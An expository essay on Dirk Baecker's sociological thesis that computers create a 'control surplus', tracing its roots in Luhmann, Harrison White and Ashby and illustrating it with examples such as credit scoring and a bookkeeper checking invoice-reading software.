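# Dirk Baecker on the control surplus and whether humans can still control computers

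## The ideas Baecker started from: Luhmann, White and Ashby

Dirk Baecker is a German sociologist at Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen who studied under Niklas Luhmann, the best-known systems theorist in sociology. Since 2007 Baecker has argued that computers give society more ways to check, compare and influence than it can handle, a condition he calls *Kontrollüberschuss*, or control surplus. His argument raises the awkward question of who controls whom when computers multiply control.

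Baecker's answer combines Luhmann's theory of communication with the network theory of the American sociologist Harrison White and the cybernetics of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Baecker co-wrote a 1990 book with Luhmann and edited several volumes of Luhmann's lectures and essays, according to his list of publications, *Schriftenverzeichnis* (Baecker, 2023). Graf (2015), in *Zum Verhältnis von funktionaler Differenzierung und Vernetzung*, a Munich thesis on Luhmann's and White's theories, reports that White began to engage with Luhmann's work only in 2000, after his student David Gibson and Baecker pointed him to it. Graf calls Baecker one of the most prominent theorists working between the two schools, and also one of the more disputed.

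### Three senses of "control"

Much of the difficulty in reading Baecker comes from the word *Kontrolle*. In everyday German it mostly means checking, as in *Passkontrolle*, the inspection of passports. The German word for directing something is *Steuerung*, or steering. English uses "control" for both, although a person can have a great deal of one and very little of the other. An auditor, for example, can read every ledger in a firm and still have no say in how the firm is run.

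Cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things, added another sense of control. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms. People normally say that the thermostat controls the room, but the room's temperature also switches the thermostat, so the influence is circular. In *Media Control*, Baecker (2012) adopts this idea from the cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville and describes control as "circular, mutual, and thus symmetrical". He uses the word surveillance for one-sided observation, which tries to replace ambiguity with something definite. Power may be involved where one party can threaten another, but Baecker treats it separately.

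A rider and a horse come closer to the human case. The rider cannot see into the horse, but remembers how it responded before and adjusts hands, legs and weight accordingly, while the horse gets used to the rider in much the same way. Baecker uses "control" in roughly this sense, to mean adjusting one's own conduct towards something opaque by using a memory of past dealings with it. Control in this sense is not command, so a surplus of it is compatible with a shortage of steering. A reader who takes "control surplus" to mean a surplus of command will think Baecker is claiming nearly the opposite of what he claims.

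### Luhmann: society as communication

Luhmann held that society consists of communication, not people. He defined communication as an event that combines three selections, which Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, lists in Luhmann's words as information, its utterance, and an understanding or misunderstanding of both. For example, a dinner guest might remark that it is getting late. The information is the hour, and the utterance is the guest's choice to mention it. Understanding occurs when the host tells the two apart and responds, by looking at the clock or fetching the coats. The event is then over, and the conversation lasts only as long as more such events follow.

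People are indispensable to this process, but on Luhmann's account they remain outside it. Only what somebody utters and somebody else takes up enters the conversation, not their thoughts. Luhmann therefore put minds and bodies in the environment of society and called their standing connection with communication "structural coupling". Because his definition does not settle in advance what kind of thing can contribute to communication, it leaves open whether computers can.

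Baecker built on the part of Luhmann's theory that concerns distribution media, the means by which communication spreads, such as writing, print or the computer. Luhmann set it out in *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997), starting at page 405. According to the theory, a new medium opens up more possibilities of communication than the existing social order can process. Luhmann called the excess *Überschusssinn*, surplus meaning. To process it, people must be able to reject most of it and take up the rest selectively. For that they need a widely shared idea of what deserves acceptance, which Luhmann called a culture form. The fullest of Baecker's early accounts is a keynote lecture, Baecker (2005), in *Die Beratung der Gesellschaft*.

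Writing is the older of the two cases. Listeners in front of a speaker know the speaker's rank and can ask what a remark meant. A written text provides neither. It is cold, as Baecker puts it, nobody can check it in person, and it undermines the authority a situation would otherwise confer. The Greeks responded with the idea of *telos*, or purpose, which Aristotle put into its classical form. One can ask of any statement, written or spoken, what end it serves and whether that end fits the order of the cosmos. In *Studien zur nächsten Gesellschaft*, Baecker (2007) stresses that this test of ends and means ruled out magic, which had been one of the chief means of finding one's way in the world. Greek life did not have to be well ordered for this to work, because the Greeks could compare the disorder around them with the norm and argue about the difference.

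This solution stopped working as print spread. Monks had revered their books and compared them only in secret, whereas printed books stood side by side in university libraries and on the market, where anyone who could read might notice that they disagreed. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne reported that he agreed with each ancient author in turn, though they contradicted one another, and concluded that his own judgement must be feeble. Luhmann found the culture form that matched print in Descartes and called it restless self-reference. On the reading that Baecker reports, "I think, therefore I am" made doubt secondary, though it is usually taken as a victory over doubt. Whatever I think, and however unsure of it I am, I am the one who thinks it. A person can then change opinions and roles while remaining the same self, and can accept or reject what others write by relating it to that self.

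The same is true of institutions. An investment has to leave the investor able to invest again, and a scientific hypothesis has to make further research possible. Neither needs a place in a cosmic order. In the 2007 book, Baecker therefore calls the culture form of print "equilibrium", meaning a balance that persists through constant movement.

Baecker himself calls the passage one of the most speculative in Luhmann's book. Luhmann framed the thesis for all media of communication, including money, power, truth and love, but demonstrated it only for distribution media. In the 2005 lecture Baecker also concedes that sociologists have not settled whether, or why, new distribution media in particular should bring about a change of epoch. He accepts the historical objection that Aristotle and Descartes were not trying to solve the problems of writing and print, but replies that their ideas arose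 from other concerns and then proved themselves in everyday life, where people put them to a use neither philosopher had planned.

That reply is fair, but it explains only why an idea stayed, not why it appeared. The theory doesn't guarantee that a suitable culture form will appear whenever a medium needs one. Baecker allows for failure in the 2007 book, where he says that a medium society cannot accommodate remains confined to marginal uses. We can still use the theory to ask what any new medium produces too much of, and what would allow people to refuse most of it. The two historical cases, both chosen by the theorist, make that question interesting but are not enough to establish a law.

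### What Luhmann said about computers

Luhmann wrote little about computers, and in 1997 he treated their place in society as unsettled. His main observation, as Baecker (2007) summarises it in *Communication with Computers*, was that the computer separates the entry of data from their retrieval, so whoever enters them does not know what someone else will later take out. The reader of a letter can at least assume that the writer meant to write those words, but a user cannot assume this of computed results, because the machine has processed the data in the meantime and no user can see how. Luhmann called computers "invisible machines" for this reason. Harth and Lorenz (2017), in *„Hello World“*, quote a stronger statement from Luhmann's 1997 book, that computers were already in use whose operations neither consciousness nor communication could access, either as they happened or by reconstruction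 afterwards.

Luhmann was more interested in whether computers could take part in communication than in whether they resemble minds. If they could, human minds would no longer be the only things structurally coupled to communication, and he thought the consequences impossible to estimate. He advised that any theory of society should keep an *Unbestimmtheitsstelle*, a place left undetermined, for that possibility.

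Luhmann nevertheless doubted that it would come about. According to Baecker in *Who Qualifies for Communication*, Luhmann thought computers were unlikely to deal with ignorance as well as knowledge, as they would have to. Baecker argues that nobody would bother to communicate if there were no ignorance to remedy or, sometimes, to preserve in the other party. A patient asks a doctor because the doctor may know something the patient doesn't. A seller keeps quiet about the lowest acceptable price because the buyer doesn't know it. In both cases the participants estimate what each side does not know, which is different from retrieving stored facts. Luhmann attached great importance to this ability, and it is the main interest of Luhmann (2017), in *Die Kontrolle von Intransparenz*, a posthumous collection that Baecker edited.

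The doubt is a prediction about machines. The definition of communication does not exclude contributions from machines, so the prediction could be wrong without damaging the rest of the theory. Harth and Lorenz see a deeper difficulty. They think the computer exposes a hidden assumption in Luhmann's theory, which claims to have left humanism behind but in practice takes the human mind as its only model of a participant. Their criticism of this model seems right, but it does not apply to the definition of communication, and Baecker later used this difference between the model and the definition.

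Luhmann also guessed at the culture form that computers would require. By Baecker's account, it was the mathematician George Spencer-Brown's idea of "form", a distinction that marks something definite while keeping in view the indefinite remainder it was picked out from. A person reading a figure on a screen would act on it while remembering that its origin is unknown. In the 2005 lecture, the surplus still consists of streams of data that people feel compelled to react to. Two years later Baecker described it as a surplus of control, which required a theory of control that Luhmann had not provided.

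### White: control among those who seek footing

White published *Identity and Control* in 1992 and a heavily revised edition in 2008. His central claim is that social life is messy and uncertain, and anyone or anything that acts in it looks for footing, a position from which to know what to expect. An identity results from that search. White applied the term to far more than persons, including firms and crowds. Each identity seeks footing through attempts at control, and because all the others do the same, it is also a target of their attempts.

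One of White's own cases is the market for manufactured goods. A producer can see what its rivals ship and earn, but not what customers would have paid for quantities it never made. It uses what it sees to choose a volume and a level of quality at which it hopes to hold a place in the market. Its rivals do the same, so each firm's choice becomes part of the evidence the others use. "The cheap brand" and "the luxury brand" are identities in White's sense. No firm had such an identity before the market formed, and each can keep its own only if the others also keep their places.

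Control here concerns which behaviour is acceptable in a relationship, which is unacceptable and which is irrelevant. Graf explicitly distinguishes it from steering. No one can exercise control from outside the network. Even finding out whether one can influence somebody takes communication, so the attempt already relies on the relationships it is meant to test. A government agency that collects reports from the firms in a market is also part of the network. The firms learn what the agency looks for and adjust what they report, and the agency becomes one more identity whose moves they watch.

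When Baecker calls control symmetrical, he can only mean that influence runs in both directions, not that it is equal. The largest producer in a market disturbs the small ones far more than they disturb it, and a prisoner who has learned to humour the guard still cannot leave. White's theory is good for showing that nobody controls without being controlled, but it is much less useful for working out how large the two influences are, which matters for many practical purposes.

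White's theory also conflicts with Luhmann's to some extent. In Luhmann's theory, a system has a boundary and consists of one type of operation. Networks have no such boundary and can include elements of every kind, such as people, stories, organisations and tools. Graf concludes that a network cannot be a type of social system and must be a separate form of order. Baecker accepts the difference and uses both theories. He treats communication as the operation that keeps society going, and the network as one way in which communication acquires structure. White's open concept of a network has a clear advantage for the question of who controls whom, because a computer can hold a place in a network before anyone has decided whether it communicates.

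### Ashby: the arithmetic of regulation

Ashby quantified control. He defined "variety" as the number of different states something can take, and his law of requisite variety states that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Paetau, in *Niklas Luhmann and Cybernetics*, counts Ashby among the cyberneticists who deeply influenced Luhmann, and Baecker regularly cites Ashby's 1958 paper on requisite variety.

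Suppose a clock has one hand, and a disturbance moves it to any of the 12 hours. A regulator sees where the hand lands and can turn it back by 0, 1, 2 or 3 hours, aiming to leave it in as few final positions as possible. The regulator can bring 12, 1, 2 and 3 o'clock back to 12, 4 through 7 back to 4, and 8 through 11 back to 8. That leaves three final positions, and two is impossible. With 12 disturbances and only 4 responses, the regulator must use at least one response for three or more disturbances, and turning the hand back by the same amount from three different hours leaves it at three different hours.

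In general, if each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, then

outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses.

Here 12 ÷ 4 = 3. In bits, the disturbances carry about 3.58, the responses remove 2, and about 1.58 remain. To hold the hand at a single hour, the regulator would need 12 responses. These figures are the best case, because they assume the regulator recognises every disturbance correctly and in time.

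The bound does not apply when a single response produces the same outcome for different disturbances. A roof, for example, keeps the floor dry in rain, hail and snow, so no separate response to each is needed. Without such a barrier, the regulator can acquire more responses, reduce the number of disturbances, or accept more outcomes.

Ashby also considered systems too complex for any regulator to match, and recommended a modest way of working that Baecker condenses into three rules: to look at what happens and not at why, to collect only as much information as the job requires, and not to assume that the system will stay the same, and so to expect to solve only today's problems. Baecker compares this with the provisional morals that Descartes adopted while still searching for certainty, which included the advice not to tear down a house while living in it. The rules are a way to deal with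 a system one does not understand, which later became Baecker's main theme.

Ashby's law takes the disturbances as given, but in a network of the kind White described, one identity's response reaches its neighbours as a disturbance. It follows, though neither Ashby nor White drew this conclusion, that a computer that gives its owner more responses also gives everyone connected to the owner more to respond to. If the regulator of the clock goes from 4 responses to 8 while the others, equipped with the same machines, increase the disturbances from 12 to 24, at least three outcomes still remain.

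## 2007: Why computers produce a surplus of control

Baecker published the thesis in *Studien zur nächsten Gesellschaft* ("Studies on the next society"), a 2007 collection of essays on subjects such as theatre, architecture, work, universities and the family. He took the phrase "next society" from the management writer Peter Drucker, who used it for the society that forms around the computer. Baecker conjectures that the computer will change society as deeply as language, writing and print did. As in Luhmann's theory, each of these media produced its own surplus and required a new culture form. Each also required a new structure form, Baecker's term for the way a society orders itself so that communication in the new medium can spread.

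| Distribution medium | Surplus | Structure form | Culture form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Reference to the absent | Tribes | Boundaries |
| Writing | Symbols | Strata | Purpose |
| Print | Criticism | Functional systems | Equilibrium |
| Computer | Control | Networks | Still being sought |

The entry for language is the most speculative. Words can refer to things a listener cannot check on the spot, such as a herd behind the hill, a dead grandfather or a god. In his 2005 lecture, Baecker described how tribal societies cope by limiting talk through secrets, taboos and rituals, so that everyone knows when to speak and when to keep silent.

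Baecker takes the culture forms of writing and print from Luhmann. Writing belonged to societies that ranked people in strata, and print to a society of functional systems, which are fields such as law, science and the economy, each with its own criterion for judging matters. Baecker compares this modern order to a library that shelves its books by subject. Criticism became the central virtue of print society. Readers who compare texts find errors, and correcting those errors upsets the balance again, which leads to further criticism.

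Older media remain in use when a new one arrives. People still talk and write letters, and they still need boundaries and purposes to do so. Baecker expects conflict where people apply one medium's culture form to another medium's problems. For example, he explains fundamentalism as an attempt to impose on society the ancient idea that everything has its proper place, even though society no longer fits that idea.

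### Why the surplus is one of control

Baecker attributes the fourth surplus, that of control, to the computer's ability to calculate. Computers also store symbols, as writing does, and let people compare texts, as print does. But in *Stadtluft macht frei*, a 2009 article on cities, Baecker argues that the computer marks a new epoch because it calculates, not because it publishes. He therefore denies that social networks and the "Web 2.0" mark a further break. On this view, what people publish online matters because computers can extract data from it.

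"Innovative Unternehmen" ("Innovative firms"), the essay that opens the 2007 book, describes the consequences for the user. Numbers and texts appear on a screen, and the user has no reliable information about who produced them, how, or with what intention. According to Baecker, the tests that worked for writing and print now only seem to help, and the user can decide only whether the information is useful here and now.

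A purchasing manager's screen might show that the firm will need 4,000 pumps in March. The forecast combines sales records, a supplier's delivery data and a formula that a predecessor bought years ago. Knowing that the forecast is for planning gives the manager no reason to believe the figure. The manager can compare it with other forecasts, but those come from similar programs, and the manager still has to decide whether to order the pumps.

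Baecker defines the control surplus most clearly in the 2009 article. Computers gather, link and evaluate data with a memory and speed people had never known before. Nobody can retrace or check this work, yet people have to base their communication on the results. Computers take part in that communication under the control of their own programs, which the other participants can neither understand nor control. Baecker thought that securities traders at their Reuters screens, doctors with diagnostic aids, engineers with design software and soldiers on computerised battlefields could say more about this than ordinary search engine users. He added that the control projects built into computers had presumably not developed a life of their own, but were no longer very far from it.

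The term covers two developments, and either can occur without the other. Computers let people check and compare far more than before, and they also carry out checks and adjustments that people cannot follow. The 2009 definition is mainly about the second. In *Form und Medium der Digitalisierung*, a paper from about 2020, Baecker stresses the first, writing that the registers and protocols of electronic media have immensely increased the possibilities of control. A log of who opened which file adds to these possibilities, yet it is easy to understand. The two developments are connected because people can use millions of comparisons only if a machine makes them, and they then no longer see how it does so. Still, evidence that computers record a great deal does not show that nobody understands them, and the thesis requires evidence of both.

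### A population of control projects

Baecker's account of the structure form draws on White's theory of identities that try to control one another. Baecker calls each network a control project, whether it succeeds or fails. A network combines people, organisations, stories, techniques and places. Its elements have fragile identities, so they can join, stay together as long as necessary, and separate again.

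Baecker describes the next society as a population of control projects that complement, cross and otherwise make demands on one another. No hierarchy or division by subject orders them overall. He calls this society ecological because unlike things live side by side in it without a common plan. It reminds him of tribal life, except that tribes resembled one another and control projects do not. His model is the work of art, which shows how it manages in circumstances it cannot control. He suspects that the same pattern occurs in new firms, love affairs, political movements and church schisms.

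The article on cities gives a more concrete example, the "posse", a word Baecker borrows from the political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri. A posse is a handful of people who pursue an unlikely project with a good deal of discipline, such as occupying a house, founding a company, recruiting for a sect or planning an attack. Posses cut across markets and town plans and exploit them, but do not make them unnecessary. With mobile phones, almost any family, business or gang can become a posse.

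Credit scoring, though not Baecker's example, can show how control projects interact. Suppose a bank buys a scoring program from a software supplier and lends to anyone who scores at least 600. The bank cannot see into its applicants, so it relies on the records of earlier borrowers. Applicants cannot see into the program either, but they learn from refusals and from one another that paying down a credit card shortly before applying raises the score.

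Suppose 1,000 borrowers score between 600 and 620, and 40 of them, or 4 per cent, default. Another 500 people then use tricks to raise their scores into this band without becoming more reliable, and 50 of them default. The bank now sees 90 defaults on 1,500 loans, or 6 per cent, and raises its threshold to 620. People who scored 610 without tricks can no longer borrow.

The supplier keeps its formula secret, so the bank compares the scores with its own losses and threatens to buy elsewhere. The supplier changes the weights, and applicants have to learn again what raises a score. Then a regulator requires the bank to give a reason for every refusal. The bank asks for a program it can explain, and the next applicants learn from its reasons what to change. The regulator can forbid a program, but it judges programs from reports that the bank wrote with the regulator in mind. Everyone involved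 has more means of control than a bank manager with a paper ledger had, but nobody has an overview. The parties are not equally exposed, because a rejected applicant goes without a loan while the bank loses one customer among thousands.

### Firms as high-reliability organisations

Baecker drew practical advice for firms from the thesis. He thought the one great strength of business economics was that a manager can justify a decision or stop a project by pointing to costs and benefits. Churches, universities, armies and hospitals rely instead on professional ideologies, which are clear about substance but make it hard to settle when an undertaking begins and ends. According to Baecker, the weakness of business economics is that it habitually excludes whatever is indeterminate, which a firm has to take into account when it works with computed results of unknown origin.

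Baecker therefore expected social psychology to guide the innovative firm. His model was the "high-reliability organisation", the subject of a 2001 book by the organisation researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, whose cases were aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and intensive care units. He relied on the *Rechner Mensch*, the human being as a computer, to coordinate work on a dangerous flight deck or keep a reactor crew alert, because prices do not help with either. People can perceive, communicate and respond to training, and they can observe and describe the conditions under which they do so. He complained that modern society had valued them only as labour or as candidates for self-realisation.

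In this model, trained people stay at the centre of the organisation because they can work with both what they know and what they do not know. A nurse might see normal values on a monitor, notice that the patient looks unwell, and fetch a doctor. In 2007 Baecker also thought it would be a long time before anyone could teach machines these abilities. That part of the argument is dated, since AI systems now perceive, converse and learn from training. The organisational point still holds, because a ward needs its staff to act on a discrepancy whether a nurse or a program notices it.

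The model fits some firms better than others. A reactor crew agrees on what a disaster would be, and its employer spends heavily to prevent one. A company with a new product often learns what failure looks like only after the launch, and it has to take risks that no reactor crew would accept. Baecker's advice therefore suits a hospital introducing diagnostic software better than it suits the innovative firms he wrote it for.

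### Objections to the four epochs

Baecker raised the main objections himself in the preface. Photography, film, the telephone and television may matter as much as his four media. Language may not be a distribution medium. It is doubtful whether anything as varied as a society has one structure form and one culture form, or belongs to one dominant medium. Media historians in the tradition of Harold Innis and Marshall McLuhan might do better to start from variety.

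Baecker does not try to refute these objections, but replies that social phenomena can be distinguished surprisingly well by asking two questions: what does a medium produce too much of, and what reduces the excess? Every society has some form of family or theatre, for instance, and the questions show how these differ between epochs. Two years later Baecker conceded that the scheme was historically rough, but defended it as a way of seeing that a new medium overburdens existing structures, where an economist might see only a fall in the cost of sending messages.

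He gives a more specific answer for film and television. Moving images turn communication into something to look at, and viewers are either captivated by it or reject it wholesale. He observes that people can easily say no to a text but find it hard to say no to an image. The computer goes further because its messages have no known author. This distinguishes computers from television but hardly explains why television has no row in the table. Images that are hard to refuse are a surplus in Baecker's sense, so by his own reasoning they should call for a culture form.

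The table could also be criticized for media determinism, the view that technology determines the shape of society. Baecker had rejected this view in 2005, using McLuhan as his example. He argued that a medium creates problems of communication and that the solutions are social. The jacket text of the 2007 book is worded less carefully and says media have a "dominating influence" on structure and culture. Baecker's argument is enough to answer strict determinism, since he allows that a society may fail to find a solution. But in every row of the table, the medium still comes first and society responds to it.

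### Nassehi's rival account

Armin Nassehi, a sociologist in Munich who also works with Luhmann's theory, reverses this order. In *Muster* ("Patterns"), Nassehi (2019) asks which problem digitalisation solves, rather than treating it as an independent variable and looking for its effects on society. He argues that a technology can succeed only where society is ready for it. Radio, for example, required people whom a broadcaster could reach as one audience, and it suited the centralised modern state.

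He answers that modern society was digital before it had computers. It had become too complex for anyone to survey directly, so states, firms and scientists looked for patterns in data. They used statistics, bookkeeping, file archives and library catalogues, and computers later made the same work far more powerful. On this account, people feel uneasy about digital technology because it reveals regularities in what they took to be individual choices.

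In *Mustern oder netzwerken?*, Scheffer (2020) compares Nassehi's book with Baecker's work and calls their diagnoses diametrically opposed. Nassehi thinks computers make a confusing society easier to survey, while Baecker thinks they help people make and drop connections so quickly that society becomes harder to predict. Nassehi also suspects that talk of "projects" follows too closely how contemporary society likes to describe itself. This is a good objection to Baecker's theory, which finds control projects in start-ups and creative scenes, where people already speak of projects.

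Nassehi and Baecker disagree less than they seem to, because they largely answer different questions. Nassehi explains why computers spread so fast, and Baecker asks what they do to society afterwards. In his 2005 lecture, Baecker noted that a society may adopt a medium for reasons only loosely connected with its later success. Banks, for example, may have bought computers to continue their bookkeeping and then found themselves in the contest over credit scores described above.

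Baecker and Nassehi disagree about functional systems. Baecker expects networks to replace them as the main order of society, whereas Nassehi sees digital technology as a consequence of the modern order. The credit score fits either view. Its network joins a bank, a regulator and a program in ways that no single field governs, yet the bank still considers whether the loan will be profitable, and the regulator still considers whether the refusal was legal. To decide between the two views, researchers would have to find out whether these criteria still determine the outcome or whether people only cite them afterwards. Scheffer thinks this is an empirical question and calls for close studies of work in parliaments, courts, laboratories and firms.

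### A culture form that keeps changing

The table leaves the culture form of the computer open because Baecker has proposed several. In the 2007 book, he said that nobody knew whether the new culture form already existed. He considered the most promising candidate to be Spencer-Brown's "form", a distinction that keeps the indefinite in view. In *Communication with Computers*, an article also dated 2007, he suggested "temporal form". This fits the book's preface, where people in the next society find their way by looking for the next step on uncertain ground. In 2009 he returned to "form", this time because it suits people who must decide at once and know that their information is incomplete.

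By 2018, complexity was the candidate for the culture form of networked computers. *Medienepochen der Gesellschaft*, a teaching chart based on Baecker's books of 2007 and 2018, lists it as that form. Baecker devotes a chapter of his 2018 book, *4.0 oder Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt*, to complexity, and the chapter's title distinguishes it from both causality and chance.

About two years later, Baecker named the fleeting form of structural coupling, a momentary connection through which, for example, a body, a mind and a machine make their complexity available to one another. They have to renew this connection each time. As a strategy, he proposed that people answer control of complexity with counter-control through complexity, so that society becomes more and less calculable at the same time. He saw a precedent in modern individuals, who became more opaque and unpredictable as the functional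 systems extended their reach to them.

This strategy can hurt the people who use it, as credit scoring shows. An applicant with an erratic record is hard to calculate, so the bank will probably refuse the loan. Unpredictability protects people who don't need the other side's consent, but it may give the other side another reason to reject those who do.

Each of the candidates asks people to act on something definite while remembering that it is provisional and that much remains unknown. Baecker also renamed the culture form of print, from "restless self-reference" in 2005 to "equilibrium" in 2007, without changing the idea very much. One can therefore read the candidates as successive attempts to describe one attitude, though he offered all of them as conjectures.

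Even on this generous reading, the culture form is very hard to test. If no candidate fits, Baecker can say that society has not found the right one yet. He also writes that people took centuries to understand what writing and print had done to society, so the evidence could take just as long to appear. The claim about the surplus is easier to test, since researchers can study whether users can trace a computed result and how people respond to being scored. That claim could be right even if every candidate for the culture form is wrong.

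A workable test of a culture form is whether it gives people an accepted reason to refuse something. The Greeks could reject magic by asking what end it served, and others accepted that as a reason. A culture form for the computer would have to give people an equally ordinary reason to reject a computed result. At present, many people accept or distrust a result because it came from a computer, which does not help them tell one result from another.

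## 2011 to 2021: Controlling machines that cannot be understood

In April 2011 Baecker published "Who Qualifies for Communication?" in *TATuP*, a German journal of technology assessment. He asked what a machine would need to take part in communication, and how people could deal with a participant whose workings they cannot understand. His answer to the second question is the closest he comes to saying whether humans can control computers.

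### Who can take part

Baecker regards the belief that only humans communicate as peculiar to modern society. People once talked with gods, spirits, animals and plants, but these stopped counting as partners in communication when humanists sought to free human beings from nature and mysticism. Luhmann's definition of communication does not restore these partners, but it does not require a human being either. Baecker therefore asked which qualities allow humans to take part in communication and whether anything else could have them.

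Baecker began with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who held that a message is informative only in comparison with the other messages someone might have sent. A guest who calls a meal "fine" tells the cook something because the guest could have said "wonderful". Anything that can do statistics and revise its expectations from experience can make such comparisons, so a spam filter would meet this criterion. Baecker also required that the parties be aware of one another. The best evidence of this awareness is error correction, in which one party points out a mistake and the other corrects it in response.

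Participants in communication need independence, self-reference and complexity. An independent participant has its own memories and expectations and can leave at any moment. Communication is an attempt to bind people, but it works only on those who could leave, and mere violence ends it. Self-reference is the ability to tell oneself apart from the conversation, which people need to decide when or why to join in. A complex participant has so many changing elements and relations that no one else can understand it. Baecker suspected that these three properties might be the same thing.

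A pocket calculator cannot take part in Baecker's sense, because it cannot decline a sum. In 2011 he thought that the time of computers taking part had probably not yet come. If engineers could build machines that corrected one another's errors, the next step would be to let them deal with ignorance, which Luhmann had doubted they would learn to do. A participant can explore a situation without first settling whether a constraint lies in itself, in the other party or in the circumstances. For example, a haggling buyer does this when the seller falls silent, since the silence may mean that the seller cannot go lower or does not want to.

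### Control as memory

Baecker writes that with a complex partner, "no understanding but only control is possible". One controls oneself and one's own part in the interaction, and he calls this control "another word for the buildup and use of a memory".

Suppose a bookkeeper uses a program that reads scanned invoices and enters the amounts. She cannot read its code. In the first month she compares all 200 entries with the paper invoices and finds 14 errors, 12 in the 40 foreign-currency invoices and two in the 160 domestic ones. She does not know why, but from then on she scans the foreign invoices as a separate batch, tells the program which currency to expect, and checks all of them by hand, along with one domestic invoice in ten. If the errors keep the same pattern despite the separate batches, her 56 checks will still catch about 12 of the 14. She has changed what she asks of the program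 and how far she trusts it, but not the program itself.

Her memory goes out of date when the program changes. An update might fix the currency errors but introduce 14 new errors, all in domestic invoices. The same 56 checks would then catch one or two on average. Her only warning would come from the domestic spot checks, which looked almost pointless before but would now have about a four in five chance of finding at least one error in the first month. Anyone who controls by memory therefore has to keep making checks that mostly find nothing.

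The bookkeeper can also read an invoice herself, an advantage that Baecker does not discuss. People can only remember errors that they recognise. A patient who receives a wrong prognosis from a diagnostic program may not find out for years, if ever, and until then has nothing to record. Baecker's kind of control therefore works less well the more people need the machine to do a task.

People also have to keep checking the computer's output. Krenn, Hunt and Parycek (2020), in *(Un)ergründlich?*, a German volume on artificial intelligence, warn that humans are of limited use as a check on algorithms if they accept predictions uncritically and ignore possible gaps in the software's logic. A bookkeeper who had found no errors for a year would probably stop checking, and could then miss errors introduced by a software update.

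### What Ashby's law allows

Baecker cites Ashby for the claim that control is enough where understanding is impossible. The law of requisite variety partly supports this claim, because it concerns the number of responses available to a regulator and does not require the regulator to know how disturbances arise. But the law also limits what such control can achieve, and Baecker does not work out this consequence.

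Suppose a seller's program can make 1,000 different offers and a buyer has 10 possible replies. If different offers always lead to different results when the buyer gives the same reply, the buyer cannot reduce the number of possible results below 100. Understanding the program would not change this limit unless it led the buyer to a new reply, because a buyer who knew which offer was coming would still have only 10 replies.

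These figures overstate the buyer's trouble if most of the differences are trivial. If a program words an offer in a million ways but varies it among only three prices, the buyer needs to respond only to the price. Buyers can also pool their experience, as they do in product reviews, or use a program of their own. Their own program gives them more possible replies, but it is another opaque machine, and they have to build up a memory of its errors too.

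Baecker warned that people might have to deal with forms of control that computers master better than people do. Such a computer would adjust to people better than they adjust to it. A buyer, for example, remembers perhaps a dozen similar purchases, while the seller's program may draw on records of a million buyers without needing to understand any of them. Both sides can exercise control without understanding, but the side with the better memory and more possible responses benefits more from it.

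Baecker's essay "Wir zählen nicht nur bis eins" ("We do not count only to one"), in the volume by Krenn and colleagues, helps explain this advantage. He argues that requisite variety makes systems less predictable in the single case but more predictable in the mass. People facing an uncertain world fall back on their experience, surroundings and goals, so anyone with enough data on these can forecast what most people will do. A company with a million customers can rely on such averages, but a customer with one decision to make needs to know about the single case, which is much harder to predict.

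### Opaque machines or a new Luddism

At the end of the 2011 article, Baecker says that if machines joined in communication, society would need structures that let the machines develop their own opacity, and a culture that supplies conventional reasons for accepting or rejecting what people attribute to computers. He suggests that the notion of "system" might serve as the culture form, which adds another candidate to his list. The alternative is another Luddism, like that of the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Baecker does not endorse it, but he writes that it "should and will be a societal option".

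He does not explain the "should", but his condition of independence suggests a reason. It requires that participants in communication be able to turn away. If people could no longer refuse the machines, their dealings with them would not be communication by his definition.

Under Ashby's law, refusing to use a program has another merit, because refusal works without matching the program's variety. A bookkeeper who enters every invoice by hand gets the same result whatever the program would have done, but she also loses the 186 entries out of 200 that it got right. A person can refuse alone only where an alternative exists, and a buyer has none once every seller uses such a program. Baecker was right to call Luddism an option for society, since it would take a law or a boycott to keep an alternative available.

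His request for structures that let machines become opaque is harder to accept. Krenn and colleagues report that civil society and politicians chiefly demand the opposite, computations that people can trace. They add that explanations are technically possible, although those given after the event cover only part of what influenced a decision, as they do when a human decides. Baecker accepts opacity because he thinks a participant in communication has to be complex, and nobody can see through something complex. We can infer from this what to expect if society admits machines as participants, but not that society ought to admit them. A loan applicant might well prefer a tool that somebody can inspect.

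The culture of reasons does not depend on whether the program counts as a participant or how much of it the engineers can explain. A hospital could make it a convention that any nurse may ask for a second reading of a computed diagnosis without having to justify the request. Staff would then have an ordinary way to refuse a result.

### From possible participants to actual ones

Baecker soon stopped treating the participation of computers as something in the future. Harth and Lorenz point out that by 2016 he included communication with computers in the concept of a social system as a matter of course. His 2018 book, *4.0 oder Die Lücke die der Rechner lässt* ("4.0, or the gap the computer leaves"), begins with a chapter on communication with machines. The 4.0 stands for the computer age, the fourth of his epochs. The other 25 chapters apply the thesis to subjects such as politics, love, sport,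 law and death.

Baecker's publisher presents digitalisation as the successor to the modern project of including the whole population in politics, law and education. Some people hope computers will complete that project by giving everyone access, and others fear they will bring it to a perverse end. In Scheffer's reading of the book, digital networking also subjects relationships to continuous checks. People in such a society check their friends and colleagues as well as machines.

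In April 2019 Baecker gave a lecture in Berlin, *Digitalisation and the next society* (Baecker, 2019), with the political scientist Jeanette Hofmann. According to the announcement, machines were now taking part in communication for the first time, and people could respond appropriately only if they understood human and social intelligence more precisely. This fits the 2011 article, in which control begins with one's own part in the interaction. It also requires more than the article did, because people are complex too, and Baecker had said that complexity rules out understanding.

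He addressed this difficulty in his 2020 essay by dividing human intelligence among several systems. The body restores its balance, the brain predicts, consciousness imagines, and society makes independent people depend on one another, while machines calculate. Baecker is unsure whether culture is a further system. None of these systems can replace another or explain it away, but a single event can bring them together. Tapping "buy" on a phone, for example, is at once a finger movement, a decision, a contract and a database entry. Each system then carries on in its own way.

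In this essay Baecker describes control as a relation between a system's autonomy and the complexity of its environment. He thinks artificial systems probably still have this problem ahead of them, but concedes that no one has managed to formulate it for body, brain, mind and society together. His conclusion that people are apprentices in a new form of complexity also applies to his own theory, because he can name the systems that have to fit together but has no method for working out which of them will yield when they don't.

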